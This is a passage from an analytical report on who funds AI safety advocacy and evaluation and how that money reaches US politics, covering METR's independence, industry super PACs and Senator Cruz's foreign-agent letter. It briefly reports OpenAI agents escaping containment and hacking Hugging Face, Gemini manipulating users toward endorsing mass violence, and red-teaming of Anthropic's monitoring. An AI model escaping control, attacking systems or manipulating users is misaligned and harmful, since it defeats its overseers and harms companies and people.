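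Some money does go to the organised right. Coefficient Giving has given $976,000 in two grants to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank that Tallinn's fund has also supported. The conservative Bradley and Scaife foundations each gave the think tank more than $300,000 a year in 2023 and 2024. Its president, Zach Graves, told Lucas that no single funder provides more than 10 percent of its revenue, and that its work influences what funders think about AI rather than the reverse.

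The two Coefficient grants are tiny beside the $351 million it committed to AI work in 2025. They show that Coefficient is willing to fund a conservative group, but not that its funding is politically balanced. However, counting only left-leaning and right-leaning grantees would leave out most of the money, which goes to university laboratories and technical research groups that belong to neither side.

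The political leanings of grantees' staff are easier to identify. Forlini cites a 2024 survey by the effective altruism movement's online forum, in which about 70 percent of effective altruists leaned left. The survey covers the movement rather than grantees' employees, but its result is consistent with Muehlhauser's impression. The 70 percent figure would be more informative if compared with figures for other people with similar education and jobs, who may lean left as well.

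According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), Bull Moose found that the movement had retained half a dozen lobbyists and firms with Republican connections, and concluded that they were there to provide cover. That may be true of some of them. But if hiring Republicans and not hiring them both count as evidence for the charge, no hiring record could count against it.

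### What the grantees ask for

Bull Moose describes the movement's agenda as opposition to the Pentagon's use of AI, to a federal law overriding state AI rules, and to the administration's plans for competing with China. The last is a poor description, since the movement supports limits on chip exports to China.

Opposition to overriding state law is common in the movement, but it is also common among conservatives. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws in Trump's main budget bill. Littlejohn's *Fighting for a Better Future* describes how a small group of conservatives who organised over the messaging app Signal helped a cross-party coalition defeat it. The margin probably overstates the opposition, because senators had little reason to keep supporting a measure that was about to lose. Even so, nearly every Republican senator voted against the moratorium,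 so the position is not distinctively left-wing.

Bull Moose also complains that the movement is copying SB 53, California's law on the safety of advanced AI, in Utah, Nebraska, Florida, Georgia and Tennessee. All five states have Republican governors.

Critics and reporters have pointed to ties between the safety movement and the sponsors of several bills. This table draws on The Stanford Review, Spitfire News, the Washington Examiner's earlier reporting on Horizon, and Ji's *The AI Bill Bernie Sanders Introduced Was Drafted in London* (2026).

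| Measure | Lead sponsor | Reported tie |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Jay Obernolte, Republican | Anthropic ranks first among his campaign contributors |
| GAIN AI Act | Sen. Jim Banks, Republican | He had hosted a Horizon fellow |
| Florida AI Bill of Rights | Gov. Ron DeSantis, Republican | Humans First, a campaign group, supports it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Rep. Ted Lieu, Democrat | Anthropic ranks second among his campaign contributors |
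| Ban on superintelligent AI | Sen. Bernie Sanders, independent, and Rep. Greg Casar, Democrat | ControlAI, a London campaign group, consulted on it |

None of these ties shows that a donor caused a bill, and two of them involve a company rather than a foundation. The list is not a representative sample either. But it includes sponsors from both parties, and the ties to the Republicans are no weaker than those to the Democrats. If the movement's money is influencing legislation, it is doing so through members of both parties.

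### Which of the links hold

Reports on donor networks connect people by money, past jobs and friendships. Documents and dates make it possible to test some of the connections.

Bull Moose says that fellowships funded by Coefficient Giving have "embedded EA-aligned personnel" in Senate offices and several departments. Horizon's history confirms the funding and most of the placements. But the documents do not establish that the fellows are "EA-aligned," because even Open Philanthropy's early recruitment notices, though slanted, did not require a shared worldview.

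The Stanford Review says that Tallinn founded and leads both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. He does finance the fund, but he does not lead the institute. He has some influence there as a board member, but its president is Max Tegmark, as even the hostile newsletter The Dossier notes in *The Missionaries of AI Doom*.

The dates undercut another of the newspaper's links. In July 2026 about 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research, with help from a nonprofit called Guidelight AI Standards. The Stanford Review ties one of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, to Bankman-Fried through Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from his FTX Future Fund. But Hedley was a director at Longview from 2024 to 2025, after Bankman-Fried's business had collapsed in 2022, so the money is not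 evidence of who was behind the letter.

Ji first claimed that ControlAI had drafted Sanders's bill in London, then published a correction. According to the TIME report he relied on, ControlAI wrote a similar British bill and "consulted on" the American one. This consultation is still significant because it connects a campaign group to the text of a bill in Congress. Ji says the group's only publicly named funder is the man who led Anthropic's first major investment round, a description that fits Tallinn.

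Of the $43 billion in Bull Moose's title, $37.8 billion has been promised but not yet given. The $5.9 billion already spent includes $3.9 billion in Coefficient grants across all its causes, and Muehlhauser wrote that far more had gone to global health and development than to AI. In his reply, *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, Singer, the philosopher whose ideas inspired the movement, cites GiveWell's estimate that donations to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives. It makes little sense to count that kind of work as part of a political machine.

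The Stanford Review makes a larger claim of coordination, citing Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his resignation on X. His X account was less than a week old, and two people active in AI safety were among the first to repost him. This is good evidence that somebody planned the publicity, but it is not evidence that a donor did. A person about to make a serious accusation against an employer has ordinary reasons to talk to a newspaper first.

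### Humans First

Most of these arguments appear in the dispute over a group called Humans First. Critics on the right call it a front for left-wing donors, while its conservative members say its views are their own.

Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* gives the fullest account of the group's origins. Transformer receives funding from Coefficient Giving, but the account includes facts that are awkward for the group. In 2025, Joe Allen, a writer and editor on Steve Bannon's programme War Room, began discussing a movement with the leaders of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. Two people from the centre incorporated the new organisation in California in January 2026, and the centre gave it a start-up loan.

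Humans First opened to the public in March as a nonpartisan movement with separate coalitions for left and right. In April it became a purely conservative group under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party activist who helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. The left coalition was to become a separate organisation. Allen, who wanted a movement without parties, quit the group.

The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* makes the harshest version of the accusation. It calls Humans First a "censorship vehicle" that effective altruists built to sell regulation to conservatives. It notes that the founders did not advertise their jobs at the Center for AI Safety, which has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. When Humans First dropped its progressive wing, The Dossier took this as proof that the group's bipartisanship had been a pretence. The newsletter's publisher,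 Jordan Schachtel, has a stake in the dispute because he advises Innovation Council Action, which sides with the industry. Sacks promoted one of his articles.

Kremer told the Washington Examiner that Moskovitz had not given the centre money for several years and that Humans First had taken none from him. "I don't know who he is," she said. She told Transformer that the group had not yet repaid the loan, but she would not say how large it was. One member, a conservative who also considers himself an effective altruist, wrote that Sacks had misrepresented the campaign.

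The critics are right about the origins of Humans First. A centre that had received millions from Moskovitz's philanthropy set up the group and lent it money, and the amount of the loan is still not public. Kremer's denial of any direct donation may be true, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the philanthropy's earlier grants helped build the centre that made the loan.

The critics have much less evidence that the conservatives involved are insincere. Allen's objection to AI is partly religious, and he had summarised his views under the name "Humans First" before the centre began planning the group with him. He has never accepted that AI will lead to humanity's ruin. The Dossier itself acknowledges that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, who both signed a related declaration, may be sincere. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking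 the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before their release. This proposal is close to the licensing system that RAND researchers had promoted in 2023, and support from so many Trump loyalists makes it hard to call left-wing.

The Center for AI Safety appears to have helped start a campaign on the left as well. Irreplaceable began in August 2026 with veterans of the climate movement and planned student walkouts at more than 100 colleges. The founder of an AI safety fellowship described it as originating from the Center for AI Safety, according to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign*. The campaign does not name its donors.

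The Future of Life Institute has taken a similar approach. In March 2026 it published a declaration of principles from a coalition of conservative media figures, faith groups, unions and progressive organisations (Hardin, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, 2026). It has also offered religious groups grants of $30,000 to $300,000 for work on AI. Donors who wanted to help one party would have little reason to organise the other party's activists, though critics can fairly object that such campaigns hide who started them.

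### Opinion in the two parties

Sacks originally argued that money had manufactured public distrust of AI. He cited polling in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the US, thought that AI's benefits outweigh its harms. The two countries differ in so many ways that the gap is weak evidence about American donors. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people mostly worried about cheating, bias and job losses, not the dangers the billionaires talk about.

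That reply is much less convincing now. By September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems and Coxon had resigned, 63 percent of Americans in a Politico poll said that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Catastrophic-risk groups had spent years preparing the public to see such events as signs of that danger. But the events were real, and a poll cannot separate their effect from that of the campaigning.

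Polls show similar views of AI in both parties. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 51 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. A more recent poll by the AI Policy Institute found support for regulatory guardrails among 82 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans. Pew is the better source, because the institute campaigns against catastrophic risk and, as Matsakis reported, anonymous donors from technology and finance paid for its launch. In the autumn of 2026 the pollster David Shor found large majorities in both parties for immediate government action on AI, even when his questions mentioned the risk from China. But voters ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues in importance, according to the newsletter thezvi.

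If donors did manufacture this concern, they did so about equally in both parties. The sharper division is within the Republican Party. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a split between technology libertarians such as Musk, the investor Marc Andreessen and Senator Ted Cruz, and populists such as Bannon and Tucker Carlson. In Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies blamed Sacks for the unpopularity of Trump's AI policy and called him "a representative of Big Tech" whose interests conflict with those of Trump's voters. Sacks may still be right about the donors, but he is not a neutral judge of them because he has financial ties to a venture capital firm with large holdings in AI.

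### What officials did with the advice

The best support for the claim that officials adopt the donors' policies comes from the Biden years, when RAND contributed to Executive Order 14110, though there is no public evidence that a donor asked for any of it.

Events under Trump do not fit the claim well. In May 2026, Sacks persuaded Trump in a last-minute phone call to drop an order that officials had prepared to tighten oversight of new models, according to The Daily Beast's account of a Wall Street Journal report. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later persuaded Trump to sign a more limited version. Trump also decided against an industry-funded regulator, on the advice of Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

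The people who blocked or weakened these plans had direct access to the president and investments in the industry. Senior members of a Republican administration wanted more oversight, and there is no public evidence that catastrophic-risk funders had influenced them. The funders may have helped create the alarm that Wiles and Bessent were responding to, but the companies' own disclosures of accidents also contributed to it.

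### The public-interest funders

The evidence of a left-leaning policy agenda is much stronger for Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar and their partners, but the evidence that they influence AI safety policy is weaker.

Personal donations are a poor test of the older foundations' politics, because the founders of Ford, MacArthur and Packard are long dead and boards now run the foundations. Pierre Omidyar's politics are easier to judge. Besides making the anti-Trump donation that the conservative press reported in 2023, he set up Democracy Fund Voice, which contributes to left-of-centre political organisations such as the Sixteen Thirty Fund, according to Lucas.

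The choice of grantees also suggests that the funders lean left. One of the groups Lucas examined, the Collective Intelligence Project, has money from both Omidyar and Ford. Its advisory council includes a former head of the campaign group MoveOn, a deputy finance chair of the Democratic National Committee and a Harvard professor who ran for governor as a Democrat. Lucas chose those names to support his argument, and he does not give the politics of the whole council. But the foundations' joint statement of 2023 supports the same conclusion and does not depend on a critic's choice of examples.

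There are exceptions here too. The Packard Foundation gave $1.7 million to the Foundation for American Innovation in 2024, more than Coefficient's two grants combined. Parts of the populist right also share some of the foundations' concerns. The AFL-CIO, whose technology institute is an Omidyar grantee, signed the same declaration on AI as Bannon and Beck. Toscano wants Trump to listen to workers as well as religious voters.

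These foundations' clearest federal partnerships, the pledge with Harris and the NSF programme on responsible technology, date from the Biden administration. CAISI's current task list does not include their main concerns. A critic can reasonably call the public-interest funders left-leaning, but it is hard to find current federal AI safety work that follows their priorities.

### What a fair test would measure

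The published reports start with a suspected network and look for connections inside it. A fair test would choose the funders first, then count every AI policy grant they made in a set period, weighted by size. Reviewers who did not know who funded each recipient would classify it as left, right or neither, based on its published positions rather than its staff's private views.

The test would also need to include rejected applications. If conservative groups rarely apply, their low share of grants may reflect the field, as Muehlhauser says. If they apply and lose to weaker proposals from the left, the funder is biased. Only the funders have these records. Coefficient Giving could let an outside researcher compare the applications without publishing applicants' names, and it could say which right-of-centre projects Good Ventures has declined to fund.

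On policy, a researcher could list the main AI bills and orders of recent years and compare each grantee's positions before and after its grant with those of similar groups that received none. Nearly identical measures from different parties would be the most revealing. A group that favored Democrats would support a testing requirement from Biden but oppose the same one from Trump, while a group that cared mainly about catastrophic risk would support both. A researcher could start with the oversight order that Trump dropped in May 2026 and the limited one he later signed.

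## The charge that the money favours speculative risks and AI companies

A critic could accept that the catastrophic-risk funders favour neither political party and still object to their money. It might draw officials' attention to dangers that never arise and away from people whom AI already harms. It might also help AI companies, especially Anthropic, in which the largest donor's foundation holds shares.

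### Present and future harms

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, attended the closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, she called the network's fixation on speculative harms "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She worried more about what existing systems do, such as spreading bias and misinformation and weakening copyright and privacy. She thought a focus on extinction would lead to "fundamentally inappropriate" policies.

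Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the computer scientist who had doubted that Congress could attend to both present and future harms, called the fear of cataclysm "speculative science fiction". He wanted to know what the claims were based on and how likely they were to come true.

He was therefore arguing both that the evidence was weak and that attention was scarce. RAND replied that analysts can study both kinds of risk, but this answers only the argument about attention, and only for researchers. A think tank can hire more people if donors pay for them, but Congress passes few technology laws and CAISI has a small staff.

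The funding is lopsided too. Coefficient Giving's $351 million for AI in 2025 was about three and a half times what the ten Humanity AI foundations have pledged per year, although much of Coefficient's money pays for technical research. CAISI's task list also leaves out discrimination and jobs, as Raji feared, but an administration hostile to diversity programmes would probably have dropped those subjects without any donor's encouragement.

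The argument about evidence looks very different after 2026. A swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). One of the two main organisations that OpenAI brought in afterwards was Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving helped to start and still finances (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). A smaller sign of the change is a footnote on the website of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. METR used to list finding new cybersecurity exploits as something AI would probably do one day, but removed it because AI systems can now do it.

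Venkatasubramanian's questions now have a partial answer, because AI agents have acted against their makers' intentions and harmed a real company. Concluding that AI could cause human extinction still requires several assumptions about how capable later systems become and whether people can stop them, and the attack doesn't establish those assumptions.

Donors worried about catastrophe also sometimes pay for work that Raji might support, which makes the line between present and future harms harder to draw. Founders Pledge describes a $500,000 grant to the research group FAR.AI, which had found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence even though it refused the same request when made directly. After FAR.AI disclosed the problem, Google cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

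But the attack did nothing to reduce bias or protect privacy. If anything, it strengthens the argument about attention, because a small agency that spends its year on runaway agents has less time for bias and privacy.

### The donors' ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

The complaint about companies starts with Dustin Moskovitz's investments and the people around him. In 2016 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, led a $50 million investment in Asana, the software company that Moskovitz ran. The next year Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the grant supported safety work and was not an equity investment. By 2023 Asana and OpenAI also shared a director, Adam D'Angelo.

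The ties to Anthropic are closer. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in the company in 2021. In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who handled AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, was one of Anthropic's four board members. Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Her brother Dario, who runs the company, is Karnofsky's former roommate.

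Moskovitz told Politico that he would put any returns from Anthropic back into his philanthropy. He and Cari Tuna moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit in early 2025, according to Forbes, as cited in Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit," he said in 2026.

This is a good answer to the suspicion that he wants to get richer. A subtler problem remains because his foundation can give away more if Anthropic does well, which gives everyone hoping for its grants some reason to want Anthropic to succeed.

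The size of the stake is not public. Forbes valued it at $500 million in November 2025 and later estimated that it was at most 0.8 percent of Anthropic. At the $965 billion valuation from Anthropic's May 2026 fundraising, 0.8 percent would be worth $7.7 billion. The latest available tax filing for the Good Ventures Foundation reports $10.1 billion in assets, but groups private investments under general headings and does not name Anthropic.

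Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires anyone who investigates a grant to keep a list of relevant family members, partners, close friends, past employers and financial interests, and to update it at least once a year. The legal team then recommends a remedy, which can range from telling the other approvers about the conflict to taking the person off the grant. Staff may not trade in companies on a restricted list, and Coefficient generally discourages them from joining grantees' boards.

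These rules would cover a programme officer married to an Anthropic executive. The published summary of the policy does not cover investments held by the donor whose money the staff give away, so the most valuable interest in Anthropic falls outside the published rules. The summary does not mention Anthropic or Good Ventures.

### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

An interest in Anthropic matters more if the funders' preferred policies would help the company. In 2023 the argument was about the licensing system that RAND's researchers favoured and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had proposed.

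Raji argued that only a few companies could cope with a licensing system, so it would entrench the leading ones. Altman had urged Congress to adopt licensing, which made critics more suspicious. Levine countered that rules aimed at the most powerful models would put costs on companies "that already have vast resources", while smaller developers would gain because their less dangerous systems would be exempt. Politico reported that many AI experts disagreed with him.

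Levine and Raji had different competitors in mind. A start-up with modest models would benefit from a rule that applied only to its largest rivals. A company trying to catch up with OpenAI would be worse off, since it would face delays and have to pay for tests and lawyers before it had OpenAI's revenue. Raji's example is more relevant to whether today's leaders stay ahead. But training a frontier model already costs so much that a licence might add little to the total, and neither Levine nor Raji gave figures.

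The charge that safety rules are a scheme to protect the leading companies applies at best to some of them, because the companies have not behaved as simple self-interest would predict. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". OpenAI's executives now call for federal safety rules, but its president has helped to fund a campaign against candidates who favour strict ones.

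### METR's funding

The worries about money and influence both apply to METR. It studies whether developers are on course to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, and it has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If it were lenient with Anthropic, the public and the government might not find out.

METR relies mainly on donations. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in new commitments for the six months to August 2026. Protos doubled this to get an annual rate of $142 million. That figure probably overstates METR's yearly income, because donors often spread a commitment over several years.

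The supporters it names include the Audacious Project (a funding programme run from TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute. It also receives money on the recommendation of Jaan Tallinn's fund, and from pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. Neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures is on the list, but it gives no amounts and ends with "many others".

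METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also turns down gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, a rule it repeats in *Why donate?* However, it uses large amounts of free access to AI companies' models for evaluations and its own research.

That rule used to be looser. In an earlier fundraising appeal in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual laboratory employees other than senior decision-makers, provided such gifts stayed below half of its funding. She acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR needed the money partly because it competes with the companies for the same researchers.

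### The allegation of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and named METR as an example. Two days later Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, published a long post on X that called for a congressional investigation. The post soon had nearly five million views.

Bass (2026) argued that the evaluator METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" and cannot risk damaging the company. He wrote that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares fund Good Ventures, the "overwhelming funder" of a network that includes METR and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. In his account, the journalists frighten the public, that fear increases demand for evaluators, and Anthropic's rising share price funds both groups.

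Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, replied that the shares had not literally gone to Coefficient. This is accurate but does little to answer the criticism, because Good Ventures pays for most of Coefficient's grants.

METR's records are a better test. Its policy on company money contradicts the claim about a payroll. Its list of donors makes total dependence on Moskovitz unlikely, since Pew and Packard would carry on without Anthropic. Bass values the shares at $7.7 billion, the top of the Forbes range, so he presents the highest estimate as the actual figure.

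Bass has stronger evidence about Tarbell, which acknowledges that Coefficient had supplied most of its funding as of 2025. Tarbell says donors have no control over its reporting, and Bass does not show that anyone commissioned an article to raise the value of Anthropic's shares.

Outsiders cannot tell from METR's donor list how much of its money comes from Moskovitz, or what share comes from people with an interest in Anthropic, because some gifts come from pooled funds and cannot be traced to their original source. METR could remove much of the doubt by publishing amounts.

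Protos describes METR's reviews of Anthropic as "curiously positive". That description fits poorly with METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's case that automated AI research posed little risk (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR judged to provide little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR also pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Two months earlier, a METR employee had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses.

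METR does criticise Anthropic in public, but none of these criticisms has done the company much harm, and they don't show what METR would do if an honest finding put a major release at risk.

A less dramatic critique from the same week is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on tracing money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Karnofsky is one example of these connections. METR's *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile from his time at Open Philanthropy, lists him as an unpaid adviser and discloses that he has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife.

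METR deserves credit for this kind of disclosure, which lets readers discount a finding if they wish, though it doesn't show how large the discount should be.

### Evaluators with a public role

METR's independence matters more because it works with governments as well as publishing research. It belongs to the NIST consortium on AI safety and to California's Cybersecurity Task Force, and it advises the European AI Office under contract. Its president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face attack in September 2026.

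That month Anthropic and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites this promise and announces that a METR team now has access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff are working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

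This is a large improvement on METR's earliest work. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* warned readers not to think that METR had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. METR had run informal trials of those models under confidentiality agreements, and had no right to share its findings outside the laboratories.

The new arrangement also makes METR's judgement more important. Officials who doubt a think tank's report can ask another expert to read it, but they may be unable to get a second opinion on an evaluator's findings because much of the evidence is secret. Anthropic says that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or commercial rivals, and that evaluators will share their evidence and conclusions instead. If the government accepts a favourable report as proof that a company has kept its promise to the president, METR is doing part of a regulator's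 job with its donors' money, although no law gives it the powers or duties of a public body.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges replied that a bank cannot send its supervisor away, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

Other ways of paying for evaluation have their own problems. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is big enough not to depend on one client, but the client still decides whether to renew the contract. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) nevertheless argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as they are in more established industries.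 Pressure from METR's donors is less direct than pressure from a company paying for its own review, but it is harder for outsiders to trace.

### The industry's election money

AI companies and their investors also spend directly on politics, on both sides. They mainly use super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaign advertising but must name their donors, and 501(c)(4) groups, which do not have to. The figures below come from Reuters, which used Federal Election Commission records for the Andreessen Horowitz total, and from Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*.

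| Group | Legal form | Known funding | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Super PAC | $50 million from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm; $25 million from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Against rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" |
| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) group | Leading the Future; probably other donors | For one national standard instead of state rules |
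| Public First Action | 501(c)(4) group | At least $40 million from Anthropic; other donors mostly unnamed | For safeguards; against overriding state rules |

The super PAC Leading the Future is trying to influence at least 48 congressional races. OpenAI says the Brockmans gave to it in a personal capacity. They have since dropped plans to give another $25 million, and Brockman told colleagues that the super PAC had become a distraction, according to a New York Times report summarised by Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

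The spending doesn't follow party lines. The Times found that the four major AI super PACs had spent $28 million supporting 21 Democrats and nearly $19 million supporting 30 Republicans. Much of it went to safe seats, where the real contest is the primary. In New York's 12th district, AI super PACs spent heavily both for and against Alex Bores, a Democrat who campaigned on AI safety and lost to the early favourite.

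Public First Action campaigns for transparency from AI companies but is less open about its own donors than its main opponent is. By the time Anthropic had given it $20 million, on condition that none of this went towards influencing federal elections, Public First Action had already sent $5.5 million to the three super PACs it funds. That money must have come from other donors, whom it would not name.

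Anthropic funds one side, while OpenAI's president and one of the company's investors fund the other, which complicates the claim that a single industry is buying the rules it wants. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a group formed to oppose Leading the Future, accused industry leaders of giving "lip service to regulation" while funding a campaign against its supporters.

The theory that safety groups serve Anthropic fits some of this evidence, since the company and the groups often want the same things. It fits less well with the opposition to the Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. The draft would have strengthened CAISI and turned the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law, in exchange for overriding many state AI laws. Leicht's *The Flood* describes how Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected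 to the Public First network, attacked the draft with advertisements against Trahan. If the network wanted a federal system that only rich companies could afford, it would have had little reason to oppose this bill. Leicht liked the draft and thinks the opposition was a tactical mistake, but he attributes it to the group's alliances with unions and child-safety campaigners rather than to Anthropic's interests.

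### OpenAI's subpoenas

Companies are also suspicious of funders. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised its plan to restructure as a more conventional business, including Encode, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute. It wanted to know whether Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owns a competitor and was suing over the same plan, was backing them.

That October, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a demand for documents, including his private messages with California legislators and former OpenAI employees. Encode was then supporting California's SB 53, and Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its opponents. He said Musk had not funded Encode. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that it was fair to ask about Encode's backers because Encode had filed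 a brief on Musk's side of the case.

Kwon had a point about funding, especially for the Future of Life Institute, to which Musk gave $10 million in 2015. Messages to legislators about a state bill are much harder to connect to the lawsuit. Even Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that the affair "doesn't seem great".

### New donors from the laboratories

OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public, which would make many of their employees rich. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their wealth to charity, according to *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The $40 billion headline figure in Smith's interview with Berger is for Silicon Valley as a whole.

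Coefficient Giving is preparing to receive some of this money. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that the organisation now runs separate funds for causes such as AI safety and invites donors who can give more than $250,000 a year. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre on philanthropy, that she had always hoped Coefficient would serve other donors too.

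Leicht is mainly concerned with what the new donors will do in politics. He finds their views vary enormously. Some want to keep the most powerful models inside the laboratories, others want to release them gradually, and some are Republicans. Washington has only a handful of AI safety groups able to take large political donations, and most have made similar tactical choices. If all the money goes through them, he expects that opponents will attack it as the work of one clique and that politicians will avoid the subject. He would rather see many competing organisations, including some that conservative candidates could work with.

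*EA as a Moloch nobody chose* raises the more basic concern that an AI company's employees could become the main funders of the organisations meant to oversee it. Moskovitz, whose fortune comes from Facebook, is at least an outside investor, whereas an employee who donates Anthropic shares may still work there and own many more.

METR wrote its ban on gifts from laboratory employees for this situation, but the ban may not be enough. An employee could give to a pooled fund whose managers then choose to support METR. The fund's gift to METR would not clearly be "made by or at the direction of" the employee, and METR already accepts money from pooled funds.

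## What Congress and the Trump administration have done about partners they distrust

Congress can demand documents from funders and advisers, and the executive branch can dismiss people or threaten a charity's tax exemption, whereas critics outside government can only publish their objections. Republicans have used or considered all of these government powers since late 2024, although most of their targets do not fund AI safety work.

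### Senator Cruz's foreign-agent letter

In a letter dated 21 November 2024, Senator Ted Cruz told Attorney General Merrick Garland that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit that studies AI policy, should have registered as a foreign agent (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The Centre was holding a conference in San Francisco that week with Britain's AI Safety Institute. Two months earlier, Cruz had challenged RAND over its part in President Biden's AI order.

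The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires anyone who does political work in the US for a "foreign principal" to register with the Justice Department and disclose the relationship, the activities and the pay. Under the text Cruz quoted, a foreign principal must direct, control or largely finance the work, and the work must serve the principal's interests. "Political activities" include almost any attempt to influence federal officials or the public on US policy. The Act exempts academic and scientific work, but Cruz argued, citing a 2023 Justice Department opinion, that an organisation loses the exemption once it advocates policies.

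He had good evidence that the Centre was politically active. Citing its own annual report, he wrote that it had commented on federal AI policy, spoken at the Senate's AI forum and lobbied policymakers in Washington. The Centre had also joined the consortium that advised AISI, and a draft NIST guide on the misuse of powerful models cited it several times.

Cruz's evidence of a foreign principal was much weaker. He showed that the Centre is British, since its leaders live in Britain and most of its directors are foreign citizens, and he called its American branch a "shell subsidiary" with a virtual office. But being foreign does not make an organisation someone else's agent. At one point Cruz called the Centre itself the principal, which would make the American branch the agent. Roten (2024) reads the letter in roughly that way in *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S.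 AI Policy*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. The case would then depend on what the branch did, but Cruz attributed the comments and lobbying to the Centre as a whole. If he meant that the Centre worked for the British government, he needed to show that Britain directed it or paid most of its costs, and he cited only the conference and some "research collaborations".

Cruz also wrote that the Centre "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy", because it lists unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. Political leaning does not affect the legal question, since a foreign group with conservative aims would have the same duty to register.

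The Senate Commerce Committee's press release, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, says that Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate, but his letter requested only information. He asked for the date of any registration by the Centre, the department's correspondence with the Centre about registering, and its communications with the Centre or other foreign counterparts under the department's own AI initiative, all by 12 December. Because Cruz was still in the minority, he could not compel the department to comply.

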